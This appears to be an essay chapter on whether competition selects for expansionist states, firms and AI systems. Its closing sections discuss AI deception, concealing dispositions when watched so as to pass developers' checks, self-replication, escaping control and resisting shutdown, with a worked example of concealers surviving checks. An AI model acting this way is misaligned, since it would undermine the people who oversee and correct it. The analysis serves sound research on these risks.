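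Rulers may also have gained by agreeing to leave one another alone. Acharya and Lee (2018), in *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System*, model recognised borders as a cartel. If rulers compete to govern the same people, they have to lower taxes, just as competing firms have to cut prices. Rulers who expect to stay in power can keep taxes high by dividing up the territory and respecting the division.

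### When balancing failed

Defensive realism draws heavily on modern Europe, where no state ever conquered all the others. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight cases from outside modern Europe, spanning more than 2,000 years. The cases contradicted the idea that systems of states tend toward a balance. Assyria and Rome each came to dominate the states around them. The threatened states often waited for others to act, disagreed about who was most dangerous, or could not copy the leader's methods quickly enough.

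China's Warring States period had the clearest outcome. Seven major kingdoms fought for generations, and Qin's rivals repeatedly formed alliances that fell apart, often because Qin made a separate deal with one of the members. Between 230 and 221 BCE Qin conquered the other six. Its dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later, but the Han dynasty rebuilt the unified empire and, with one interruption, ruled it for four centuries. Whether Qin's expansion succeeded therefore depends on whether one judges it by the ruling house, which soon lost power, or by the institutions it had built, which survived.

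Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman have since argued that a balance among several great powers depends on circumstances and that a sufficiently strong and culturally adaptable conqueror can end it. In Europe, religious and later national divisions frustrated such conquerors at least as much as armies did, according to the summary in King's College London's *Anarchy and Empire*. Nobody has a good general account of when a balance will last and when a conqueror will end it. The University of Queensland's research project *Balance of Power vs. Empire in International Relations*, which began in 2022, started from this gap.

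### Three ways for conquest to lose money

Balancing is only one reason why taking may cost more than it brings in. Suppose a ruler is considering an attack on a neighbouring province. Let V be what the province would yield over time, R the cost of ruling it, p the chance that the attack succeeds, C the cost of the campaign, and B the cost of the enemies the attack makes. The attack pays if

p(V − R) > C + B

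With V = 100, R = 30, p = 0.6, C = 20 and B = 10, the left side is 42 and the right side is 30, so the attack is worthwhile. If rivals react more strongly and B rises to 25, the right side becomes 45 and the attack is no longer worthwhile.

Defence dominance means that holding resources is much easier than taking them by force. It lowers p and raises C. If better walls halve the chance of success to 0.3, the left side falls to 21 and the attack becomes a net loss even if no third state objects. Italian engineers produced such a change around 1500 by answering siege guns with low, thick, angled fortifications that could hold up an army for months. Terrain can have the same effect, and Cederman and colleagues found that states lost less land where the ground was rough. Mearsheimer accepts a version of this argument, since he thinks oceans make it nearly impossible for a great power to conquer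 the whole world. His theory therefore predicts a struggle for regions. Jervis pointed out in 1978 that where defence dominates, a state can also arm itself without frightening its neighbours. This removes much of the insecurity from which offensive realism starts.

Overextension arises when a state takes on commitments faster than it gains the means to meet them. Each conquest can pass the test above while all of them together fail it, because a longer frontier borders on more rivals and the same army has to defend all of it. The political scientist Robert Gilpin described a life cycle of great powers along these lines, and *Social Expansion versus Social Fragmentation* (2008) lists the factors he thought drove it, including technology, the economy, international obligations and the need for military spending. Philip II of Spain had silver from the Americas and the largest empire in Europe,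 but he fought the Ottomans, the Dutch, the English and the French, and defaulted on his debts four times between 1557 and 1596. Spain still kept most of its empire for generations afterwards, so overextension can take a long time to remove an expander, and by then its neighbours may have copied it or disappeared.

In the formula, R is the cost of ruling the conquered. If it rises from 30 to 60, the left side falls to 24 and the attack is no longer worthwhile, however easy the victory. This cost has varied widely. During the Thirty Years' War, Sweden took so much from the German lands it occupied that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home. Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a sufficiently ruthless occupier can profit even from modern industrial economies, as Nazi Germany did from occupied western Europe. Nationalism raised the cost. The Habsburg and Russian empires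 never managed to govern all their peoples directly, and Cederman and colleagues consider this failure one of the causes of the empires' collapse.

Transport and communications also affect how states expand. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* models competition as making states larger whether they are thinly or densely connected. Thinly connected states become loosely governed empires, while densely connected ones become centralised, because governing new land from the capital is worthwhile only when communication is easy.

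### Conquest in the last two centuries

About half of the countries on a world map of 1816 no longer exist. *State Death* (2007), by Tanisha Fazal, examines which ones disappeared and finds that buffer states, those lying between two rivals, were the most vulnerable. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first, so it may annex the territory even if it would have been content to leave it neutral. The best-known example is Poland, which Russia, Prussia and Austria divided among themselves in the eighteenth century. When survival depends this much on location, it depends less on a state's own conduct. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between disposition and fitness is weaker, because peaceful and aggressive states alike can lie between two larger enemies.

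Since 1945 conquerors have hardly ever eliminated a state, which Fazal attributes to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted and enforced. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, many of them too small to resist a determined neighbour. Territory in Europe has also become less concentrated. The measure that Cederman and colleagues use stood above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century, peaked at about 0.37 during the Second World War, and fell to 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up.

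Small conquests have continued, however. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) compiled a fuller list of attempts and found that seizures of part of a state remained much more common than scholars had thought. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, attackers have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war, which Altman calls a fait accompli. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. If states were obeying a norm against taking land, these small seizures should have declined too. They have not, so Altman concludes that the danger of starting a war restrains states. His later book extends the data to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024 (New Books Network, *Taking Territory*).

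His evidence is hard to reconcile with a strong norm against all conquest, but it fits the formula above quite well. An attacker who picks an empty, undefended island keeps C, R and B low. V is low too, so the motive for seizing it is unclear. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, found that the material or ethnic value of the land explains few of these seizures. They trace many of them to career incentives inside armed forces, where being seen to take territory can help an officer get promoted. A state can therefore keep seizing land that does it little good. Here selection within an organisation favours acquisition even where selection between organisations is weak.

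### Technology and the treatment of citizens

Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in "Anarchy as Architect" (International Studies Quarterly, 2024) that competition can also determine how a state treats its own people. States with more effective internal structures outcompete others or induce them to change, and which structures are effective depends on technology. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence, quotes their conclusion that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". A technology that looks beneficial can therefore leave people worse off if it makes unequal states more competitive.

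The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in 1954 that societies tend to be more equal when they need a large share of the population to fight. A state that depends on a few armoured horsemen has to keep them happy, whereas one that depends on millions of conscripts has reason to give ordinary people votes, schooling and pensions. If that is right, good treatment of citizens spread in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly as a correlated trait, tied to raising soldiers and taxes. The success of liberal states in that period is then weak evidence that they will succeed if technology lets rulers fight and raise revenue without most of the population.

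MacInnes presented historical cases of this kind at a workshop in July 2025. Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research institute, replied with a model from evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of which strategies spread when success depends on what others do. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Patell argued that some equilibria preserve citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. An equilibrium here is a mix of strategies that competition does not push the population away from.

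Patell's result rules out the strongest version of the argument, that competition must strip away whatever does not add to power. It is less reassuring as a forecast, because two competitors is a special case. Europe had 263 states in 1490 by Abramson's count. States also may not reach a good equilibrium even if one exists, just as Choi and Bowles's simulated foragers were not bound to end up at peace. The two positions are compatible if technology sets how much a state gains by neglecting its people, and the number of competitors affects whether other states can avoid doing the same.

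### Which of the five conditions held

Three of the conditions varied a great deal between periods.

| Setting | Did gaining help a state to last? | Did taking pay? | Did others punish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China before 221 BCE | Yes, until one state was left | Yes, for Qin | Alliances kept failing |
| Europe, 1490–1790 | In wartime, but large states often ended through dynastic unions | Often, for large states that attacked | Sometimes |
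| Europe, 1790–1945 | Yes, if the state stopped in time | For limited conquests | Bids to dominate the continent |
| The world since 1945 | Very little, because few states die | Mostly for small, weakly defended areas | Large conquests, usually |

Offensive realism fits the Chinese case best, and defensive realism fits Europe after 1790. Even in Europe, rivals punished attempts to dominate the continent much more reliably than expansion as such. Prussia fought three short wars between 1864 and 1871, united Germany under its king, and then stopped, and no coalition formed to undo its gains. When Germany tried to expand further in the twentieth century, it lost two world wars and much of its territory. Competition of this kind favours states that take what they can at little risk and know when to stop, rather than states disposed to acquire without limit.

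The other two conditions are variation and inheritance. States clearly differed in how expansionist they were. Inheritance is much more doubtful, because a new ruler or a lost war can change a state's aims while the state itself survives. Sweden was one of the most aggressive powers in Europe in the seventeenth century, but it lost most of its Baltic empire in 1721 and has not fought a war of its own since 1814. Sweden survived, but the Swedes changed what their state was trying to do. In the Price equation, that change belongs to the redesign term.

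## Whether markets select firms that seek growth

Firms fail far more often than states do, so selection has more chances to act on them. About half of new firms close within five years, according to research reviewed in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015). The firms that run AI systems face this risk too, and they decide which systems run and in how many copies. If markets favour firms that seek growth, AI systems could do more and more work that serves expansion, even if no system had any drive to expand.

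### Success without foresight

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that nobody can do this under uncertainty, because every decision has a range of possible outcomes. He argued that economists can still predict which firms will survive, because those that make a profit stay in business and those that lose money disappear, whatever their managers were trying to do.

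He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, although they look far-sighted. If the petrol stations move to another road, some of the travellers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route. Similarly, a rise in wages favours firms that happen to use little labour, even if every manager ignores the rise.

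On this account, a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not the highest possible profits. A family brewery that earns a little each year and pays it all out to the family can survive indefinitely. Alchian also warned against reading too much into long success. If a million pairs of Parisians tossed coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped when its first winner was back to even, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A company's size and age are therefore poor evidence of any disposition unless we know how many similar companies started alongside it.

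Alchian named imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave a fuller account in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), in which firms inherit routines, or regular ways of hiring, setting prices, doing research and choosing investments. New staff learn the routines from colleagues, so a routine can outlast everyone who devised it. Profitable firms expand, and their routines then govern more of the industry's work, while firms with poor results look for better routines, often by copying. A rule to put most of each year's profit into new capacity is also a routine, so a firm can pass on a disposition to grow more dependably than a kingdom could.

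The economist Edith Penrose rejected biological analogies for firms in 1952. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she argued that an analogy explains something only if the two processes have enough in common, and that firms differ from organisms because the people in them have motives and make decisions. She also thought that talk of natural selection made the growth of big business look inevitable and distracted from ethics and public policy. Late in life she became much friendlier to evolutionary economics.

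In 1955 Penrose wrote that "a predisposition to grow is inherent in the very nature of firms", and she traced it to the businessman's search for profit. If she was right, the first of the five conditions is only weakly met, because firms differ little in how much they seek growth. Markets would then be full of growth-seeking firms because people set up firms to grow, and selection would explain little of the pattern.

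### How strongly markets select

Economists have measured selection for efficiency much more carefully than selection for ambition. One method splits the change in an industry's average productivity into two parts, much as the Price equation does:

ΔΠ = Σ s̄ Δπ + Σ Δs π̄

Here π is a firm's productivity, s is its share of the industry's workers, Π is the industry's average productivity, and a bar marks the average of two successive years. The first sum is the contribution from firms becoming more or less productive, which corresponds to the redesign term. The second is the contribution from workers moving between firms, which corresponds to selection.

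Dosi and colleagues applied this formula to data from 2000 to 2007 on 36,144 manufacturing firms in four countries, then tested how well productivity accounted for differences in firms' sales growth. The figures below are medians across industries.

| Country | Share of productivity growth due to shifts between firms | Variation in sales growth explained by productivity | Variation explained when lasting differences between firms are added |
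|---|---|---|---|
| France | 10% | 19% | 41% |
| Germany | −1% | 18% | 65% |
| United Kingdom | 6% | 14% | 40% |
| United States | 9% | 15% | 52% |

Productivity grew almost entirely because firms improved, and hardly at all because better firms took over from worse ones. This was as true of the United States and Britain as of France and Germany, although many people would expect freer markets to select more harshly. Selection had little effect even though firms differed widely. In a typical British industry, a firm one standard deviation above average produced more than three times as much per worker as a firm one standard deviation below.

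The small effect of productivity came almost entirely from changes in productivity. Firms that had recently improved grew faster, but firms that had been ahead all along did not. Dosi and his co-authors suggest that this is because an industry contains several separate markets. Fiat's small cars do not compete with Ferraris, so comparing the two companies' productivity does little to predict which will gain customers. An improvement at Fiat, however, helps it compete with its actual rivals. If so, selection within each small market may be stronger than the table implies. The data also could not distinguish a firm that closed from one that stopped reporting, so the study measured selection only through growth, not through failure.

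Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied plant failures in American industries for which they could observe prices and quantities separately. Most studies measure productivity by revenue, which mixes how much a plant makes from its inputs with how much it can charge. An efficient plant tends to charge less, so its revenue understates its efficiency. After separating the two, the team found that efficiency and strong demand both helped plants survive, and that earlier work had understated both effects. Markets therefore select directly for profitability, so an inefficient plant with loyal customers can outlast an efficient plant without them.

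Even profitability may not lead to growth. *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* (Secchi, 2010) found that efficient Italian and French firms earned persistently higher profits, but that neither efficient nor profitable firms grew much faster than others. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) found that productivity improved new American firms' chance of survival while profitability had no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with the 2008 result. The studies agree more on growth than on survival. Many firms that could afford to expand do not, and they stay in business.

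This matters for growth-seeking because it means a firm can gain resources without multiplying. Efficiency gives a firm a larger share of the market only if the firm seeks to expand. Of two equally efficient bakeries, the one that keeps opening profitable new shops gains market share, as the acquisitive freight agents did. But the one that pays its profit out to its owner may last just as long.

Lasting differences between firms explain more of their growth than productivity does in all four countries. Dosi and his colleagues think these differences may include finances, internal structure, culture and level of aspiration, but they measured none of them. A strong wish to grow could therefore account for much of the effect or almost none of it. Finding out would require data on firms with similar products and efficiency but different rules for reinvesting profit.

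Managers may also want more growth than is good for the business. The economist Robin Marris argued in 1964 that their pay and standing rise with the company's size, and that the threat of a takeover limits how far they can pursue it at the shareholders' expense. Such a takeover penalizes expansion, so the fifth condition depends partly on how easily outsiders can buy a badly run company.

### The saver and the spender

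There is a clearer theoretical case for selection in favour of accumulation. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, asked which investors keep their wealth in the long run if everyone can trade freely and the economy does not grow without limit. Willingness to take risks turns out not to matter. What matters is patience and the accuracy of an investor's beliefs. The two combine in a survival index that Blume and Easley (2008) set out in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*:

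survival index = log β − D

The discount factor β is the weight an investor gives to consumption next year compared with this year, so a patient investor has a β close to 1. D measures how far the investor's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero if they are exactly right. If an investor's index is below the highest in the market, their share of consumption shrinks toward zero.

Suppose demand for some product is equally likely to be high or low each year. A saver with a β of 0.98 wrongly puts the chance of high demand at 60%, which makes D about 0.020 and the saver's index −0.041. A spender judges the odds correctly but has a β of 0.94, which gives an index of −0.062. If the two start with equal wealth, the saver will typically have about eight times as much as the spender after a century, despite being worse at forecasting. A larger error would outweigh the saver's patience.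 If the saver put the chance at 70%, the saver's index would fall to −0.107 and the spender would typically end up wealthier.

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models firms whose owners cannot borrow and must divide each year's revenue between their own consumption and the next year's production. If all owners are equally patient, firms that maximise profit drive out the rest. If some owners are more patient than others, their firms can outlast more profitable ones. For example, a firm that turns each dollar invested into $1.06 and reinvests 96% of its revenue grows by 1.8% a year, while one that turns each dollar into $1.10 but reinvests only 90% shrinks by 1%.

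Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner reached a starker result in 1999, which Blume and Easley's 2008 survey describes. In an uncertain world, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends will almost certainly fail eventually, because it pays out cash that it could have kept as a reserve against bad years. Other policies give a firm some chance of surviving for ever. After a long time, nearly all the surviving firms did not maximise profits for their owners.

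These models come closer to selection for an expansionist disposition than the studies of productivity do, because a habit of keeping and reinvesting resources spreads in them. But a saver may be content with a large reserve and not want to control anything else. The results also depend on the setting. According to *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010), markets can fail to select for accurate beliefs if consumption grows too quickly or if people cannot trade against every risk.

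When firms can raise money from outside, markets select among investors rather than directly among firms. Blume and Easley's 2002 paper includes examples in which investors with mistaken beliefs grow richer and keep firms that do not maximise profit in business by continuing to fund them. Such a firm survives because of its investors' beliefs about it, which may not match its performance.

### AI companies in 2025 and 2026

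Much of the growth of AI companies has depended on such investors. The Information reported that OpenAI took in about $4.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2025 but used up $2.5 billion in cash. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 and $30 billion in February 2026. Its funding announcements put its annualised revenue at about $1 billion at the start of 2025, more than $5 billion that August and $14 billion in February 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026.

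Companies have spent on a similar scale. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a joint venture that planned to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and in February 2026 told investors to expect roughly twice as much that year. Mergers gave Elon Musk's AI company xAI another source of support. It combined with the social network X in March 2025, and the rocket company SpaceX acquired it in February 2026.

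An AI company that chose not to expand would have struggled to keep up in these two years, because training and running better models takes more computing power and investors pay for the prospect of growth. That is some evidence for the third condition, but weaker evidence that the market selects companies for wanting more than they need. Much of the new capacity serves customers who are already paying, and they may be choosing these companies for the quality of their models. In that case, the market is selecting for quality, and appetite for growth is only correlated with it. There are also few leading developers, and all of them are expanding, so there is hardly any variation to select from.

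Fast expansion can also ruin a company. A developer that signs contracts for data centres years ahead must pay for them even if demand disappoints. An organisation that grows faster than its managers can handle also becomes less efficient, which economists call the "Penrose effect". Investors have so far covered most of the costs of expansion for the largest AI companies, which delays any test of whether it is profitable.

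### Racing and caution

Competition may also reward carelessness. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this risk as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

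When two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ to overtake a leader with safety level s. Its expected payoff is then also just below s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it accepts defeat, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader stays ahead by setting its safety level no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises the level to 0.6.

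Additional teams increase the danger here because they narrow the lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second-best by an average of a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, since a team that knows exactly how close its rival is can cut its precautions accordingly.

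All the teams in this model have the same attitude to safety, and they become careless because they calculate that it gives them an advantage. In the terms of the Price equation, this is redesign rather than selection. Selection occurs if some teams refuse to adjust. A leader that insists on full safety with a lead of 0.3 loses to a follower that chooses a safety level just under 0.7, and a series of such races would eliminate the cautious teams. That race still ends more safely than the one between two calculating teams, though, because the follower can win without cutting its precautions any further.

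The model assumes that there is a single prize for whoever finishes first, and that carelessness carries no penalty unless it causes a disaster. AI companies today sell competing products at the same time, and a company whose product harms people can lose customers, face lawsuits or attract regulators long before anyone wins a race.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Investors once valued Character.AI, which let people chat with invented characters, at more than $1 billion. Families sued the company over the deaths of minors who had used the service. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, since running a popular chatbot is also expensive, but at first it looks as if the market and the legal system removed a company that had grown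 too carelessly.

Most of what the company built is likely to outlast the company. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, pending court approval. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the service will keep running and users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. Google had already hired the founders in 2024 and licensed the company's models.

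Selection clearly acted against the owners, who lost nearly all of their shares' former value. It affected the service much less, since the new owner can run the same characters for the same adult users. American bankruptcy law often lets a buyer take over a business free of earlier claims, so the service may be better placed to grow than before. Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors fits the case well, because the company, the interactor, failed while much of what could be copied passed to the buyer.

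Character.AI ended its most criticized practice, open-ended chats with minors, through a redesign while it was still in business. It announced the change in October 2025, while facing lawsuits and pressure from regulators. The bankruptcy may yet change how other companies behave, if their investors conclude that growth among young users is not worth the legal risk. But if the new owner keeps the features that made the service hard to stop using, those features will have survived the company's failure.

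## Whether AI systems are bred or evolve on their own

People decide whether to keep, change or delete nearly every AI system in use. The new owner of Character.AI's platform, for example, will make these decisions about its characters. Farmers make similar decisions about cattle, and nobody expects cattle to take control from them. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about whether people will keep making these decisions about AI systems, and whether this offers much protection against takeover when the people choosing compete with one another.

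### From variation to selfishness

Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that there is reason to worry because natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development.

Hendrycks supports the second premise with Lewontin's three principles. AI systems vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. Successors resemble their predecessors because developers modify earlier versions, imitate rivals and reuse data and training methods, and some systems spread more than others. Web browsers went through something similar when Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome. Microsoft now builds its Edge browser on the same technology as Chrome.

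Competition among companies and armed forces then determines which traits last. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus a few more, so it will generally do better. Companies with the stricter rule either relax it or lose business. By the same reasoning, agents do better if they gain influence and resources, or if so much depends on them that nobody dares switch them off. As agents prove reliable, companies save money by checking them less. Eventually they let agents manage bank accounts, hire staff and design the next agents, which leaves fewer human decisions that could limit selection.

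On this account, careful developers can't solve the problem alone, because their altruistic systems lose ground to selfish ones that others build. Hendrycks doubts that the processes behind altruism in animals would help. Animals help others that can repay them, but people may have little to offer a much more capable AI. Animals also help their kin, but AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to us. Hendrycks has more hope for better training objectives, regulation, and an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks an agent's harmful actions.

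The argument is weakest in its use of the word "selfish". Hendrycks applies it to behaviour that helps a system spread, often to the detriment of others, whether or not the system intends it, and says that an AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. A spreadsheet program that put bookkeepers out of work would also be selfish by this definition. Such selfishness has surely spread with automation, but that isn't evidence that AI systems increasingly acquire more than their tasks require. To show that, Hendrycks also needs the fourth and fifth of the five conditions, that power-seeking and loose constraints give systems an advantage and that punishment won't keep up.

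### More and less Darwinian populations

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development may well meet Lewontin's principles but deny that selfishness follows. They borrow the idea of a "Darwinian space" from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. This space places populations by how closely they resemble the textbook case of evolution, in which copying is accurate but not perfect, most changes are small, and success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Slime moulds are a marginal case because they have no clear divide between generations, and most computer viruses are marginal because they multiply but don't vary.

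Here is a rough placing of three populations on four such dimensions:

| | Wild animals | States | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear moments of reproduction | Yes | Rarely | Yes, when someone copies or trains a model |
| Faithful inheritance | Very | Loose | Exact for copies, variable for new models |
| Borrowing between lineages | Rare | Common | Very common |
| Foresight in what survives | None | Some | A great deal, so far |

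A lineage is a system together with all the systems copied or designed from it. An animal's useful traits normally reach only its descendants, whereas AI developers take methods and code from their rivals. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as lineages mix in this way. Borrowing does weaken selection for traits that merely accompany success, but it can speed up the spread of traits that cause it. If the acquisitive freight agents are spreading only because they make fewer mistakes, rival firms can copy whatever makes them accurate without copying the acquisitiveness. But if acquisitiveness itself earns the money, rivals will copy it, and it will spread faster than it could by descent alone.

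Foresight is more important to Boudry and Friederich's case. Engineers can partly predict what a change will do, so they don't have to wait for lucky mutations. People also choose which versions to release. Boudry and Friederich think this choice has the greater effect, because even if every change were random, people choosing among the results would keep different ones from those that would win an unsupervised struggle.

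They also class empires and human societies as marginal cases, because societies grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce. If they are right, the history of states is weak evidence about AI systems that copied themselves in the wild, where selection would be much closer to the textbook case. That history may be a better guide to the present, because states, like AI models, had people with foresight in charge who borrowed from one another. The rulers of Qin's rivals understood the danger and formed alliances against it, but Qin still conquered them all, so even a marginally Darwinian process can remove most of its participants.

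### Domesticated does not mean safe

Boudry and Friederich prefer to compare AI systems to domesticated animals. Biologists usually define domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Dogs are a clearer case, since breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and produced many meek, obedient breeds. This process satisfies Lewontin's principles, yet its results are nearly the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of selection, which includes breeding, to show that AI systems undergo selection, but switching to a narrow one, limited to blind selection, to show that selection makes them selfish.

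The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to all of Hendrycks's case. The story of the two companies and the law is about what people choose when they have competitors, so it doesn't rely on what happens to animals in the wild.

According to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, current selection mostly favours the opposite of selfishness. Customers want friendly, accurate systems, and firms hurry to correct chatbots that encourage suicide or urge people to leave their spouses. Heylighen's explanation of animal drives supports this view. Natural selection gave animals internal reactions that act in its place, such as a distaste for bitterness that makes them spit out a poisonous berry before it kills them. An AI system that spreads by pleasing users has no comparable history of surviving by getting food or defending territory.

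A submissive agent can still serve an expansionist owner. If a firm tells its obedient freight agent to buy every warehouse in a port, the agent will try. Boudry and Friederich note that people have also bred dogs to fight, and that an army could breed AI systems for lethality while fully controlling their reproduction. Selection for obedience makes agents less likely to expand on their own account, but whether their owners will expand depends on how competition affects firms and states.

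Boudry and Friederich also consider a system that understands how people are judging it and pretends to be docile. Such a system must already be selfish, they reply, so using it to explain how selfishness evolves risks being circular. A Darwinian explanation would need systems to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers ever reacting effectively, and they see no good reason to expect that. This is a good answer to the claim that selection would create selfishness from nothing. But training could also produce an acquisitive system by accident, without many generations of selection. If tests missed the trait, the developer might release thousands of copies. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside because they aren't Darwinian. In the Price equation, the trait would enter through the redesign term and spread through the selection term, and people affected by it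 would have little reason to care whether its origin was Darwinian.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this "going feral", the term used when domestic animals escape and breed on their own.

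### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Müller and colleagues, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, make almost the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, what spreads depends on success in an open environment. Tierra, an old program in which digital organisms compete for memory and processing time, is a small, contained example of an ecosystem scenario. It has produced parasites, and parasites of those parasites, that nobody designed.

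The two sides disagree about how close AI development is to an ecosystem. Müller and his co-authors point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and successful versions become the parents of new ones. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents become parents. He is right, so the system is a breeder scenario for now. Harris adds that people control which of an AI's proposed successors run, but not which ones it proposes.

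Farmers bred animals and plants for traits such as fur colour or stalk size, which made no difference to the farmers' control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports the team's warning that this will make the systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves. An agent with a web browser and a payment account could use the same skill to get around an obstacle in its task or a safeguard, so greater skill makes it more able to escape control, though not more inclined to.

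The team also argues that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one acquisitive agent in a thousand conceals its disposition by behaving well when watched, and a developer's check catches half of these concealers but 99% of other acquisitive agents. Concealers make up about 5% of the remaining acquisitive agents after one check and 71% after two. Yet only 35 of every 100,000 acquisitive agents remain after both checks. The method works well unless the survivors multiply, so who controls copying matters a great deal.

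In July 2026 PNAS published *Domesticated, not feral*, a short version of Boudry's criticism, along with a response, *Reply to Boudry*. In the response, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. As systems grow more complex, breeders can judge them only by outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that deception gives systems leverage over people, which a system might use to gain further abilities. If these included copying itself with variation, breeding could give way to an ecosystem in which systems evolve on their own. They note that some AI systems have already copied themselves without permission, though not as a result of evolution.

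Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that developers may have to judge AI systems by outward behaviour, but says breeders always did, choosing dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a capable AI system may know what its developers are looking for, while a puppy doesn't. Boudry also argues that a deployed language model has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, since its future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds. That may be true of one conversation, but if customers renew agents that appear to have finished the job, a design that is good at giving that impression will gain copies even if it has no desire for them. Boudry's better reply is that developers respond to deception by retraining, which makes it a disadvantage whenever they notice it.

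The two sides disagree less about policy. Müller and his co-authors invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that people have used the principle to block beneficial technologies, including nuclear power and vaccines, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects some to get loose eventually anyway. He thinks they would be hard to eliminate, but that defenders with well-behaved AI systems could keep them in check, much as security firms do with computer viruses.

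### The five conditions in dispute

Hendrycks and the defenders of domestication agree that AI systems differ and that successors inherit traits. They disagree mainly about the last three conditions.

| Condition | Hendrycks | The domestication view |
|---|---|---|
| Systems differ | Yes, because buyers want different things | Yes, but designers choose many of the differences |
| Successors inherit the difference | Yes, by copying, retraining and imitation | Yes, but borrowing and fresh designs blur lineages |
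| Gaining resources leads to more copies | Yes, since influential systems are harder to replace | Only if the people who control copying want it to |
| Taking pays | Often, because looser limits leave more options | Doubtful, because customers prefer docile systems |
| Nobody reliably punishes it | Likely, as competition and deception weaken oversight | Unlikely, because developers retrain systems that misbehave |

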